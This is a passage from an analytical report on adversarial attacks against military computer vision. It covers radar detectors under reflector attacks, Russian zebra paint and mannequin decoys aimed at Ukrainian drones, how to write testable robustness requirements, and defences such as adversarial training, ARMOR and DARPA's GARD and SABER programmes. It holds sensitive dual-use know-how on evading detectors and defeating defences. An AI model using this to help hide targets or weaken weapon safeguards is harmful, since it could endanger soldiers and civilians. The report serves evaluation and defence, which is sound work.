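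The radar experiment, in which simulated reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, tested a crude method alone. To interpret these figures, it helps to know how researchers calculate the measure. They sort the detector's boxes from the highest score to the lowest. At each correct box, they work out the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. They average these values over all the real objects of one type, counting zero for any object the detector never found, and then average over the types:

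$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} p_{c,i}$$

Here *C* is the number of types, *n*_c the number of real objects of type *c*, and *p*_{c,i} the precision when the detector finds object *i*. Some versions smooth the precision values first. Suppose an image contains three tanks, and the detector's boxes are, in order, correct, false and correct. The precision is 1 at the first tank found and 2/3 at the second, and the missed tank counts as zero, so the average precision is about 56%, although the detector found two of the three tanks.

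The RAND test counted a box as correct only if it was in the right place and had the right label from ten vehicle types. Some of the fall to 32% may therefore come from vehicles that the detector found but mislabelled, which would be of little help to an enemy trying to stay hidden. The published figures don't separate mislabelled vehicles from missed ones.

Zhang and colleagues placed the reflection of a 1-foot-wide reflector at the centre of each vehicle, which required no gradients. They also searched for better positions for three reflectors by testing every possible location on a few images. The best arrangement put the reflectors close together near one vehicle, which a soldier might have guessed.

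Retraining restored the score to 56%, but in a test that favoured the defender, who knew where the reflector would be. Enough of the vehicle also remained visible. The researchers did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide everything nearby.

Red could instead use a transmitter to put false information into the radar image. This is harder, since Red has to track the radar accurately, but it could fool the analysts as well as the software. The researchers saw no reason for Red to go to that trouble and then add only noise that fools a neural network.

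### Tyres, stripes and mannequins in Ukraine

Russian forces have tried many cheap disguises that may be aimed at machine vision. The earliest were old tyres laid on the wings of parked bombers, which TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* dates to about August 2023. TWZ suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare sensor images with stored ones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane", according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Her remark supports TWZ's suggestion, but she gave no failure rate.

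Photographs of Russian military trucks painted black and white appeared around the end of May 2026. 24sata's *RATNE ZEBRE Ovako se Rusi brane od ukrajinskih dronova*, which relays TWZ's analysis, describes two designs, one with broad straight stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels. Ukraine was then attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the US-made Hornet drone. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, citing The Telegraph, reports that a monitoring group located 130 such strikes in May.

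Experts disagreed about the paint. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at the Military Academy of Belgium, told RFE/RL that unfamiliar patterns would certainly affect a detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the tactic might be more effective than many people realise, but not for long. The Ukrainian site Defense Express dismissed it in comments carried by UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"*. The site pointed out that navies invented this "dazzle" paint in the First World War to make a ship's course, speed and distance hard to judge with optical instruments, and that machine vision works differently. This objection is weak, because a pattern can disturb a detector even if the painters copied it for the wrong reason. The site's stronger objection is that an operator using a thermal camera may not see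 the stripes at all.

More disguises followed. OBOZ.UA's *Российскую военную технику массово перекрашивают в гражданские цвета* reports that Petro Andriushchenko, head of Ukraine's Centre for the Study of the Occupation, saw military trucks painted blue in occupied Mariupol in July and orange from August. Centrum.cz's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* describes pictures from September of small Baltic Fleet warships painted to look like house fronts, and notes that nobody has verified the effect in combat.

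In November 2026, Russian forces began setting up dummy positions along roads in occupied territory, as Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports. They put uniformed mannequins and fake machine guns on pickup trucks to imitate the teams that shoot down drones. A Russian military channel admitted that it was hard to say how well this worked, according to The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026).

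A decoy can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. The Hornet reportedly costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL. If a $500 dummy position has a 10% chance of drawing in one drone, it costs the drone's operator $600 on average, and the drone might otherwise have hit a truck. RAND's reassuring finding about attacks that hide targets does not extend to decoys.

Ukraine uses decoys too. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that the steel company Metinvest had supplied 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023. The commander of Ukraine's air force later said that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and air-defence systems. This claim comes from one side, but it describes a result, which the accounts of Russian stripes and mannequins don't.

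### Why stripes may work without any computation

Humphreys explained the stripes as an out-of-distribution input. A detector learns from thousands of labelled pictures which colours, textures and edges tend to appear together on a military truck. If almost all the trucks in those pictures are dark green, the detector can use green as evidence for "truck", even though the colour is incidental.

Painting stripes on a truck hides some of the evidence a detector uses and adds misleading edges. Suppose a simplified detector adds up points for each feature and reports a truck if the total is 5 or more. The outline contributes 3 points, the wheels 2 and the green paint 2, so an ordinary truck scores 7. Stripes remove the points for colour and half the points for the outline and wheels. The score falls to 2.5 and the detector misses the truck, even though the enemy didn't know how many points each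 feature was worth.

An attacker with gradients could find the feature that matters most and make a smaller change. The crude method makes up for not knowing this by changing almost everything. Faint random changes to pixels tend to cancel out, but repainting a whole truck is a large change. In the digital tests on car roofs, random patterns had much of the effect of computed ones, which also suggests that an uncomputed pattern can seriously impair machine perception.

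The drawback is that the painters can't predict the result. Another detector might give the outline 8 points. The striped truck would then still score 5, and the detector would find it. High contrast could also make a vehicle easier to distinguish from the road.

According to De Cubber, military detectors may be particularly sensitive to new paint because developers may deliberately keep them from generalising too far. For example, developers want a detector trained on military buses to ignore school buses. An enemy has to change a vehicle less to evade a detector that recognises only a narrow range of appearances.

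Blue and orange paint may work differently, by making military trucks look familiar to the detector rather than strange. They resemble tankers and road-repair vehicles, which the developers may have taught the detector to ignore. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* points out that civilian colours can also mislead a human operator, or make the operator spend time checking the target. The civilians who drive real tankers and repair trucks bear much of the risk, because an operator who no longer trusts the colour may attack them by mistake.

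### What nobody has published

No public source gives measurements of how well the tyres, stripes, civilian colours or mannequins work. No one has published a comparison of how often drones detect or hit disguised and undisguised vehicles, or a test of a fielded detector on striped trucks. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* notes the lack of reliable data on the mannequins.

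Videos of strikes can't show by themselves whether the stripes protect trucks. Suppose analysts find 3 striped trucks among 130 destroyed ones. If 2% of all trucks on the road have stripes, chance alone would produce about 3, which would suggest the paint did nothing. If 10% have stripes, chance would produce 13, and the paint may have prevented about three quarters of the losses among striped trucks. But those trucks may also have had better escorts or driven on safer roads.

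The purpose of the disguises is also partly a guess. TSN's *Россияне начали красить военные грузовики в другой цвет* reports that Andriushchenko said he didn't know whether the change to orange was meant to confuse AI or the blue paint had run out. Focus.ua's *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* attributes the explanation for the mannequins to analysts who studied the pictures.

No one has confirmed which Ukrainian drones choose their own targets. UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж (фото)* describes the Hornet as able to find and hit vehicles autonomously. Russian bloggers make a similar claim about a version called Hornet-2. But Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. According to RFE/RL, the operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then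 flies to it unaided.

The stripes can still help when a human must authorise the strike. If one operator oversees several drones and looks only at objects the software has flagged, the operator never sees a truck that the software misses. TWZ's analysis likewise suggests that the paint is probably meant to hinder the search rather than the final dive. But if the operator watches the video directly, the stripes may attract attention. A July 2026 article in The Economist, carried in translation by Infobae, reports that people still fly most combat drones remotely.

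### Repainting against retraining

Humphreys expects a cycle. Ukraine would have to retrain its software on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with wartime radar applies here. They estimate that a countermeasure takes days to weeks to develop and that new software takes hours to send out. At that pace, a pattern could stop working within weeks of being noticed.

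An army that repaints slowly may lose much of the benefit. Suppose its first repainted truck appears on day zero, the army repaints at a steady rate and finishes after *P* weeks, and the defender updates its model after *L* weeks. If the paint works fully until the update and not at all afterwards, the average protected time per truck is

$$\bar{t} = \begin{cases} L^2/(2P) & \text{if } L \le P \\ L - P/2 & \text{if } L > P \end{cases}$$

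If repainting the trucks takes six weeks and the defender needs three weeks to counter the new paint, a truck gains only about five days of protection on average, and half the trucks gain none. If the defender needs ten weeks, the average rises to seven weeks. The army can gain more protection by repainting its trucks out of sight and sending them out together.

Conspicuous paint makes the defender's first step easy. Pictures of the striped trucks spread online within days. The developer can also add stripes to stored photographs instead of waiting for thousands of real examples. It can vary the colours at random during training, so that the model relies more on shape and the next repainting achieves less. TWZ raised the possibility of training drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

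Retraining can also introduce errors. An expert quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag similar-looking things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

This problem is worse for civilian colours. Suppose 10 orange military trucks and 190 orange civilian ones use a road each day. A model that learns to flag every orange truck will find all 10 military ones, but 95% of the orange trucks it flags will be civilian. The developer needs to find some other difference, such as the shape of the cab, and there may be none if the army also uses ordinary commercial trucks. A crude disguise can therefore keep working through many updates if training the model to detect it would endanger civilians.

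The public record doesn't show who is winning. The change from stripes to blue to orange took about three months, which is consistent with RAND's estimates but doesn't prove that each colour was a response to a new Ukrainian model. Brave1, which has an interest in saying so, told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia.

### When a computed pattern becomes attractive

The case for ordinary deception is weaker if the defender's detector has already been trained on the obvious disguises. A detector trained on trucks of every colour may ignore stripes, spots and swirls, in which case painting on another random pattern wouldn't help. An enemy with a good proxy for the detector could still search for a pattern that the training didn't cover. As the ranking of detectors in fog and under attack showed, resistance to unusual inputs doesn't guarantee resistance to computed ones.

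Such a pattern would still have to transfer to the updated model and remain effective by the time it reaches the sensor. If the defender changes its model every few weeks, the enemy also has to keep paying for new computation and paint. The most likely users are therefore states protecting a large fleet or a few very valuable objects, such as launchers that have to stay in the open.

The other reason to compute a pattern is to avoid making people suspicious. An operator will notice a zebra-striped truck, but might accept one with slightly unusual camouflage that a computer had adjusted to confuse the detector. RAND's sound experiment gives this some support, since the computed clips were the hardest to tell from normal recordings.

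In the same experiment, though, the lower sampling rate also escaped human notice, and it did more damage. Orange paint can also get past an operator, and it requires no computing. A computed pattern has an advantage only if the vehicle must remain visible, a person may look at it, and the detector has learned to recognize vehicles in the simpler disguises that such a person would accept.

More automation won't necessarily favour computed patterns. If software does more of the searching and fewer people watch the video, conspicuous paint becomes less risky, and an army can go back to painting stripes whenever it faces a detector that hasn't been trained on them.

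## Setting robustness requirements and testing against them

Once an army has worked out what an enemy could do to its perception system, it has to tell the manufacturer what the system must withstand. "The drone shall be robust to adversarial attacks" is too vague, because the manufacturer can choose an easy test and truthfully report that the drone passed. A testable requirement specifies what the attacker wants, what it knows and what it may change in the scene. It also specifies the distance, the sensor, what effect on the mission counts as failure, and how often the army will accept that failure.

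### A sample requirement for the attack drone

The numbers in this sample are illustrative, and a real programme would take them from its own threat assessment.

> After an operator selects a military truck in daylight, the drone shall reach that truck in at least 90% of approaches while an enemy tries to make the drone lose track of it. The enemy knows the camera and the public detector that the developer started training from, but does not have the model's final weights. It may cover up to 4 square metres of the truck with printed or painted patterns, whether or not it used a computer to design them. Each approach starts 300 metres from the truck and uses the production camera, computer and software. The drone shall not steer into another vehicle, a building or a person in more than 1% of approaches. The tester shall demonstrate both rates with 95% confidence.

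Each part closes a loophole:

| Part | In the sample | How a weak drone could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Make the drone lose the chosen truck | The developer tests only whether "truck" becomes "bus", which may not affect the steering |
| Knowledge | The camera and the public detector | The developer computes the attack on an unrelated model, and it doesn't transfer |
| Permitted change | 4 square metres of pattern | The developer tests faint pixel changes that no truck crew could make |
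| Range | From 300 metres to the truck | Most test images come from too far away to show the pattern |
| Sensor | Production camera, computer and software | The test uses sharper images than the drone will record |
| Mission measure | Where the drone ends up | A good average over all frames hides a failure at the end |
| Failure rate | 10% and 1%, with 95% confidence | Five successful flights count as proof, although a drone that fails 45% of the time could manage that |

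Suppose the army had required only that the detector find the truck in 90% of frames under attack. A drone flying at 30 metres per second and recording 30 frames per second takes 500 frames over the last 500 metres. In the first 400, the camera can't resolve the pattern, and the detector finds the truck in 98% of them. In the last 100, it finds the truck in only 60%. The average is 90.4%, so the detector meets the requirement even though it performs worst just before impact.

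To show a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, the tester can fly 89 approaches and allow at most four failures. A drone with a true failure rate of 10% would pass slightly less than 5% of the time. Drones that meet the requirement can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 3% would pass 87% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% only 54%, so the manufacturer has to aim for a rate well below 10% to be likely to pass.

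Testing the 1% limit on wrong targets takes more approaches, about 300 without an error. A 0.1% limit would take about 3,000. Few programmes could fly that many, but they can fly more by carrying the camera and computer on a reusable aircraft that pulls up at the last moment. They can also add simulated approaches, after checking that the simulator gives the same results as real flights under the same conditions.

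The tester should repeat the approaches with no pattern and with a plain sheet of the same size. If the drone fails 6% of the time with nothing on the truck, 8% with a plain sheet and 9% with a computed pattern, it has met the requirement, and most of its failures are not caused by adversarial attacks. The army should also set a minimum performance without an attack. Otherwise the manufacturer could meet the robustness requirement by making the drone worse on ordinary trucks.

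### Whether to assume that the enemy has the weights

The sample assumes a grey-box enemy, which some specialists would call too lenient. In AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, an article for an association of military communications specialists, Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute argues that machine learning needs to be intrinsically more robust before armies rely on it against adaptive opponents. An attacker without access to a model can approximate a white-box attack through transfer. He says researchers at his institute have demonstrated this many times, but he gives no success rates. The unencrypted computers from Zaporizhzhia support his argument, because they show that a maker can't count on keeping a drone's contents secret.

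White-box testing also has a mathematical advantage. An attacker who has the weights can still use every method open to an attacker who doesn't. If *D* is the most damage an attacker can do with the same permitted changes to the scene, then

$$D_{\text{black}} \le D_{\text{grey}} \le D_{\text{white}}$$

A drone that withstands the best possible white-box attack will also withstand attacks by an enemy who knows less about its model, so the army doesn't have to guess what the enemy has learned. But testers never know whether they have found the best possible attack. The damage they measure may be less than *D*_white, the damage that attack would do, so passing the test is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

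The opposing argument is that defending against unrealistic attackers wastes money and can make the system worse at its job. Gilmer and colleagues and the RAND study both support this view. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, cautions that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. Such results don't necessarily show how well the attacks would work in military operations.

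Whether hardening the drone is worthwhile depends on how often it meets an attack. If hardening raises the success rate against trucks carrying white-box patterns from 40% to 70% but lowers it against ordinary trucks from 92% to 84%, the overall success rate improves only when more than 21% of trucks carry such patterns.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a programme can test against an attacker without funding a defence against it. The army can use the white-box result to judge how badly the system could fail if its weights leaked, and the result against the likely attacker to decide what to fix now.

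| Test result | What the programme should do |
|---|---|
| Fails against the likely attacker | Fix the weakness before fielding the drone |
| Passes against the likely attacker, fails against a white-box one | Field the drone, protect the weights and have a tested replacement model ready |
| Passes against both | Spend the money on other weaknesses |

The programme can set priorities by multiplying the improvement from each fix by how often the enemy is likely to use the method it counters. Suppose one fix cuts failures against white-box patterns from 40% to 20%, and another cuts failures against ordinary striped paint from 25% to 10%. If 5% of trucks carry the patterns and 40% have stripes, the first fix prevents one failure in 100 approaches and the second prevents six, so the money should go to the second. The programme should keep the 40% failure rate against white-box patterns on file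 and reconsider it if the enemy recovers an intact drone or computed patterns start to appear on trucks.

FRAME, a civilian scoring method, automates a similar ranking. It scores each attack by how feasible it is for the chosen attacker, how much it would harm the system and how often it succeeded in published research. Shapira and colleagues, who developed the method, tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and report that its rankings agreed well with experts' rankings. An army would have to replace the published success rates with its own, because a rate from a digital test would rank an impractical attack too high.

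### What the defences cost

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. At each step of training, the developer computes an attack on the current model and trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from the start of this reference, and the outer part is ordinary training. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each training step takes about 11 times as much computation. The model learns to resist only the changes in *S*.

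Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In *ARMOR*, a study of defences for aerial detectors, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite one adversarially trained detector that lost 36% of its mean average precision on such images, and another that had to be trained from scratch on a large dataset. When they tried adversarial training on a few hundred aerial images, it was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting. Military developers may have just as few labelled images of a rare launcher.

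A developer can instead exploit a weakness of many patterns, which work only at certain sizes. Zhang and colleagues recommend training several models to recognise the target, each at a different scale, and combining their outputs. If the outputs differ, a person can check the image. The researchers report no test of this defence, and an attacker who knows about it can compute a pattern against all the models at once.

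Using several models also requires more computing power and training data. If one model takes 30 milliseconds per frame, three take 90 on the same computer. At 30 metres per second, an attack drone would then fly 2.7 metres between detections instead of 0.9. The delay matters less for a surveillance feed that analysts review later. For users who can't use several models, Zhang and colleagues suggest a single one that recognises targets at the smallest possible scale. The sensor can then stay further away, and the enemy needs a larger pattern.

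Input preprocessing changes the image before the model sees it. In an extreme version, the RAND team shuffled the pixels in a way that Red would find hard to copy. This made Red's attacks much less effective, however much Red knew about the model. The shuffling also destroyed some of the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on, and reduced accuracy by 20%.

That is a large loss. If it was 20 percentage points, Blue's accuracy on clean images fell from 73% to 53%. Suppose shuffling made the attack harmless, so that accuracy under attack was also 53% instead of 18%. Shuffling would still raise Blue's overall accuracy only if the enemy attacked more than 36% of its images. The protection also depends on keeping the shuffling rule secret. An enemy that recovers the rule from a captured drone can account for it when computing its attacks.

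A fourth defence is to keep spare models. Blue splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and fields one. If the weights leak, Blue switches to a model the enemy hasn't seen, which turns a white-box attack back into a black-box one. But each model learns from less data: under a black-box attack, a model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while three models each trained on a third of it kept only 10% to 12%.

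After the weights leak to Red, switching to a spare gains Blue 2 to 4 points over the 8% that the single model kept. Before the leak, Blue loses 6 to 8 points by using a weaker model. On these figures, the spares would give a net benefit only if the enemy had the weights for at least 60% to 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise this defence only when a white-box attack is very likely.

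Blue could avoid the loss by training its spare on the same full dataset from a new random start. In RAND's knowledge experiment, an attack computed on a proxy with Blue's data and architecture left Blue with 10% accuracy. A leaked model and a retrained spare would also share data and architecture, so the spare should do about as well under attack as one trained on separate data, without weakening the model Blue uses first. None of these accuracies would be good enough in the field. A spare that also had a different architecture might be more useful, but the developer would have to test whether attacks on the first model transfer to it.

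### Why the test attacker must know about the defence

A defence can stop existing attacks simply because they weren't designed to get past it. An enemy who discovers the defence can compute a new pattern that defeats both it and the detector. In the umbrella experiments, patterns computed this way got past one of the tracker checks almost every time.

Sometimes a defence only hides the gradient. If the software rounds or compresses the image before passing it to the detector, a small change to a pixel may not affect the output, and an attack that follows the gradient fails. The model can still have the same weakness, and an attacker can exploit it by replacing the rounding or compression with a smooth approximation while computing the pattern, then using the pattern on the real system. A manufacturer that reports only that gradient attacks failed may have measured how well the defence hides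 the gradient instead of how robust the model is.

Wang and colleagues tested their own defence, ARMOR, against an attacker who had its design and weights. The attacker puts a printable patch on the roof of their own car to evade a YOLOv3 detector previously trained to find cars in other aerial images. Wang and colleagues used 780 training images and 63 test images of the street from Du and colleagues' experiments.

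The developer first fine-tunes the detector on ordinary images of the street. The second phase uses images in which each car carries a patch of random pixels and everything outside the labelled boxes around the cars is black. The black background forces the model to rely on the car itself, and the random patch trains it to recognize a car despite a patch. The third phase mixes the original images back in, because otherwise the detector learns to treat anything that isn't black as a car and reports many false ones in normal images. The method doesn't require computing attacks during training, or any labels beyond those a detector already needs.

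The table gives each detector's average confidence in recognising the real cars. A detector normally reports a car if its confidence is at least 0.50.

| Patch on the roof | Further training only | Best of the other defences | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Computed without knowledge of the defence | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Computed against the defence | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

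One of the other defences looks for patches and masks them. In one example it masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car under the mask. The researchers suggest that smooth, printable patches look too normal for this method to find reliably.

ARMOR did much better than its competitors, but 0.62 is an average, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.20. If they followed a bell curve, about 27% would fall below the detection threshold of 0.50, and the detector would miss those cars. The researchers then tried five variations of the attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Average confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The strongest variation, which started from a random pattern instead of one computed for the undefended model, produced the 0.48. An enemy will use that variation, so a tester who averages the five results and reports 0.56 overstates the defence's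 robustness.

The gains persisted with a printed patch on a real car, where average confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR, 0.38 with further training alone and 0.01 with neither. The attacker who made that patch didn't know about the defence, so the experiment doesn't show how ARMOR would handle a printed version of the strongest attack. The defence also worked on drone footage of a car park, where confidence stayed at 0.71 against a patch computed to defeat it.

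Motion blur is a more serious limit for the attack drone. The researchers filmed fast-moving, palm-sized toy cars and ran detectors trained on the original street on the footage. Without a patch, ARMOR's confidence fell to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector given only further training. With a printed patch, ARMOR scored 0.59 and the other detector 0.23. Under the same bell-curve assumption, ARMOR would miss about 29% of blurred cars without a patch, while the other detector would miss almost none. ARMOR would then be the better choice only if more than about 44% of the cars carried patches. This is a rough estimate from a few toys, and training on blurred images might remove the problem. The result shows why the sample requirement specifies the production camera and a real approach.

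For an acceptance test, the army should give its testers the defence's code and weights, enough time to try several attacks, and instructions to report the most damaging one. If the defence relies on a secret, such as a rule for shuffling pixels, the testers should attack it both with and without knowing the secret. The difference in results shows how much protection the army would lose if the secret leaked.

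### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA has run two programmes on this problem. GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, aimed to replace defences against single attacks with ones that work against broad categories of them. DARPA's *GARD* lists what the programme released to the public:

- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defences;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences;
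- APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches in real scenes;
- a collection of "test dummies" from Google Research that represent common approaches to building defences.

According to DARPA (2021), Armory lets testers change a scenario and run it again to see whether a defence withstands a range of attacks. The programme's manager told ExecutiveGov (2021) that the aim was to help researchers understand how their ideas work and avoid common mistakes that weaken their defences.

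GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for it that year and nothing for the next. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which can adapt them for military use. DARPA official Matt Turek called GARD's defences state of the art, but DARPA doesn't appear to have published figures showing how well they protect a military system. GARD's clearest public result is therefore a better set of testing tools.

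Those tools mainly test models. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to test whole vehicles with a red team, a group that plays the enemy. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the development process.

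DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" and notes that nobody has practically demonstrated the published attacks in operational settings. Both sides of the white-box dispute could cite the lack of a demonstration. It fits RAND's view that such attacks are hard to carry out, but DARPA also says the Pentagon has only a limited ability to check its fielded systems, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that those systems are secure.

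In 2025, DARPA planned a two-year programme to test vehicles that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. After four months of preparation, the red team would spend nine months testing unmanned ground vehicles in four exercises, then do the same with drones. In its answers to bidders, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) explains that another team would give the red team details of the vehicles at the start and as it planned the exercises. A successful attack would therefore not show that an enemy without those details could do the same, so the published results will need to state what the red team knew.

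SABER is under way. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests (Kitware, 2026). If the original schedule started with one of these contracts, the ground vehicle exercises would have begun between June and September 2026, and the drone exercises would follow in 2027. DARPA has apparently not released any results yet.

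### What US and UK rules require

Military rules call for realistic testing but leave the details to each programme. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, applies to the attack drone. The January 2023 version requires developers to show through realistic tests that a weapon works as intended against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. A patterned panel on a truck is a practicable countermeasure, so a tester has good grounds for including one. The directive does not specify how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has, or set a maximum failure rate.

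The directive also requires new tests after changes to a system. If a drone's maker replaces the model's weights every few weeks, a full set of 300 approaches could take longer than the model stays in use. The programme could run a smaller fixed set of approaches after each update and repeat the full test when the architecture, camera or training data changes substantially. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so an army would have to set its own rules for an unarmed supply vehicle or surveillance aircraft.

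In the UK, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into instructions for the teams that develop and use it. One principle requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. JSP 936 covers unarmed systems too, but it likewise sets no pass mark for a detector facing a printed pattern. In both countries, a manufacturer could satisfy the general wording with a weak test unless the contract specifies the attacker, the conditions and the acceptable failure rate.
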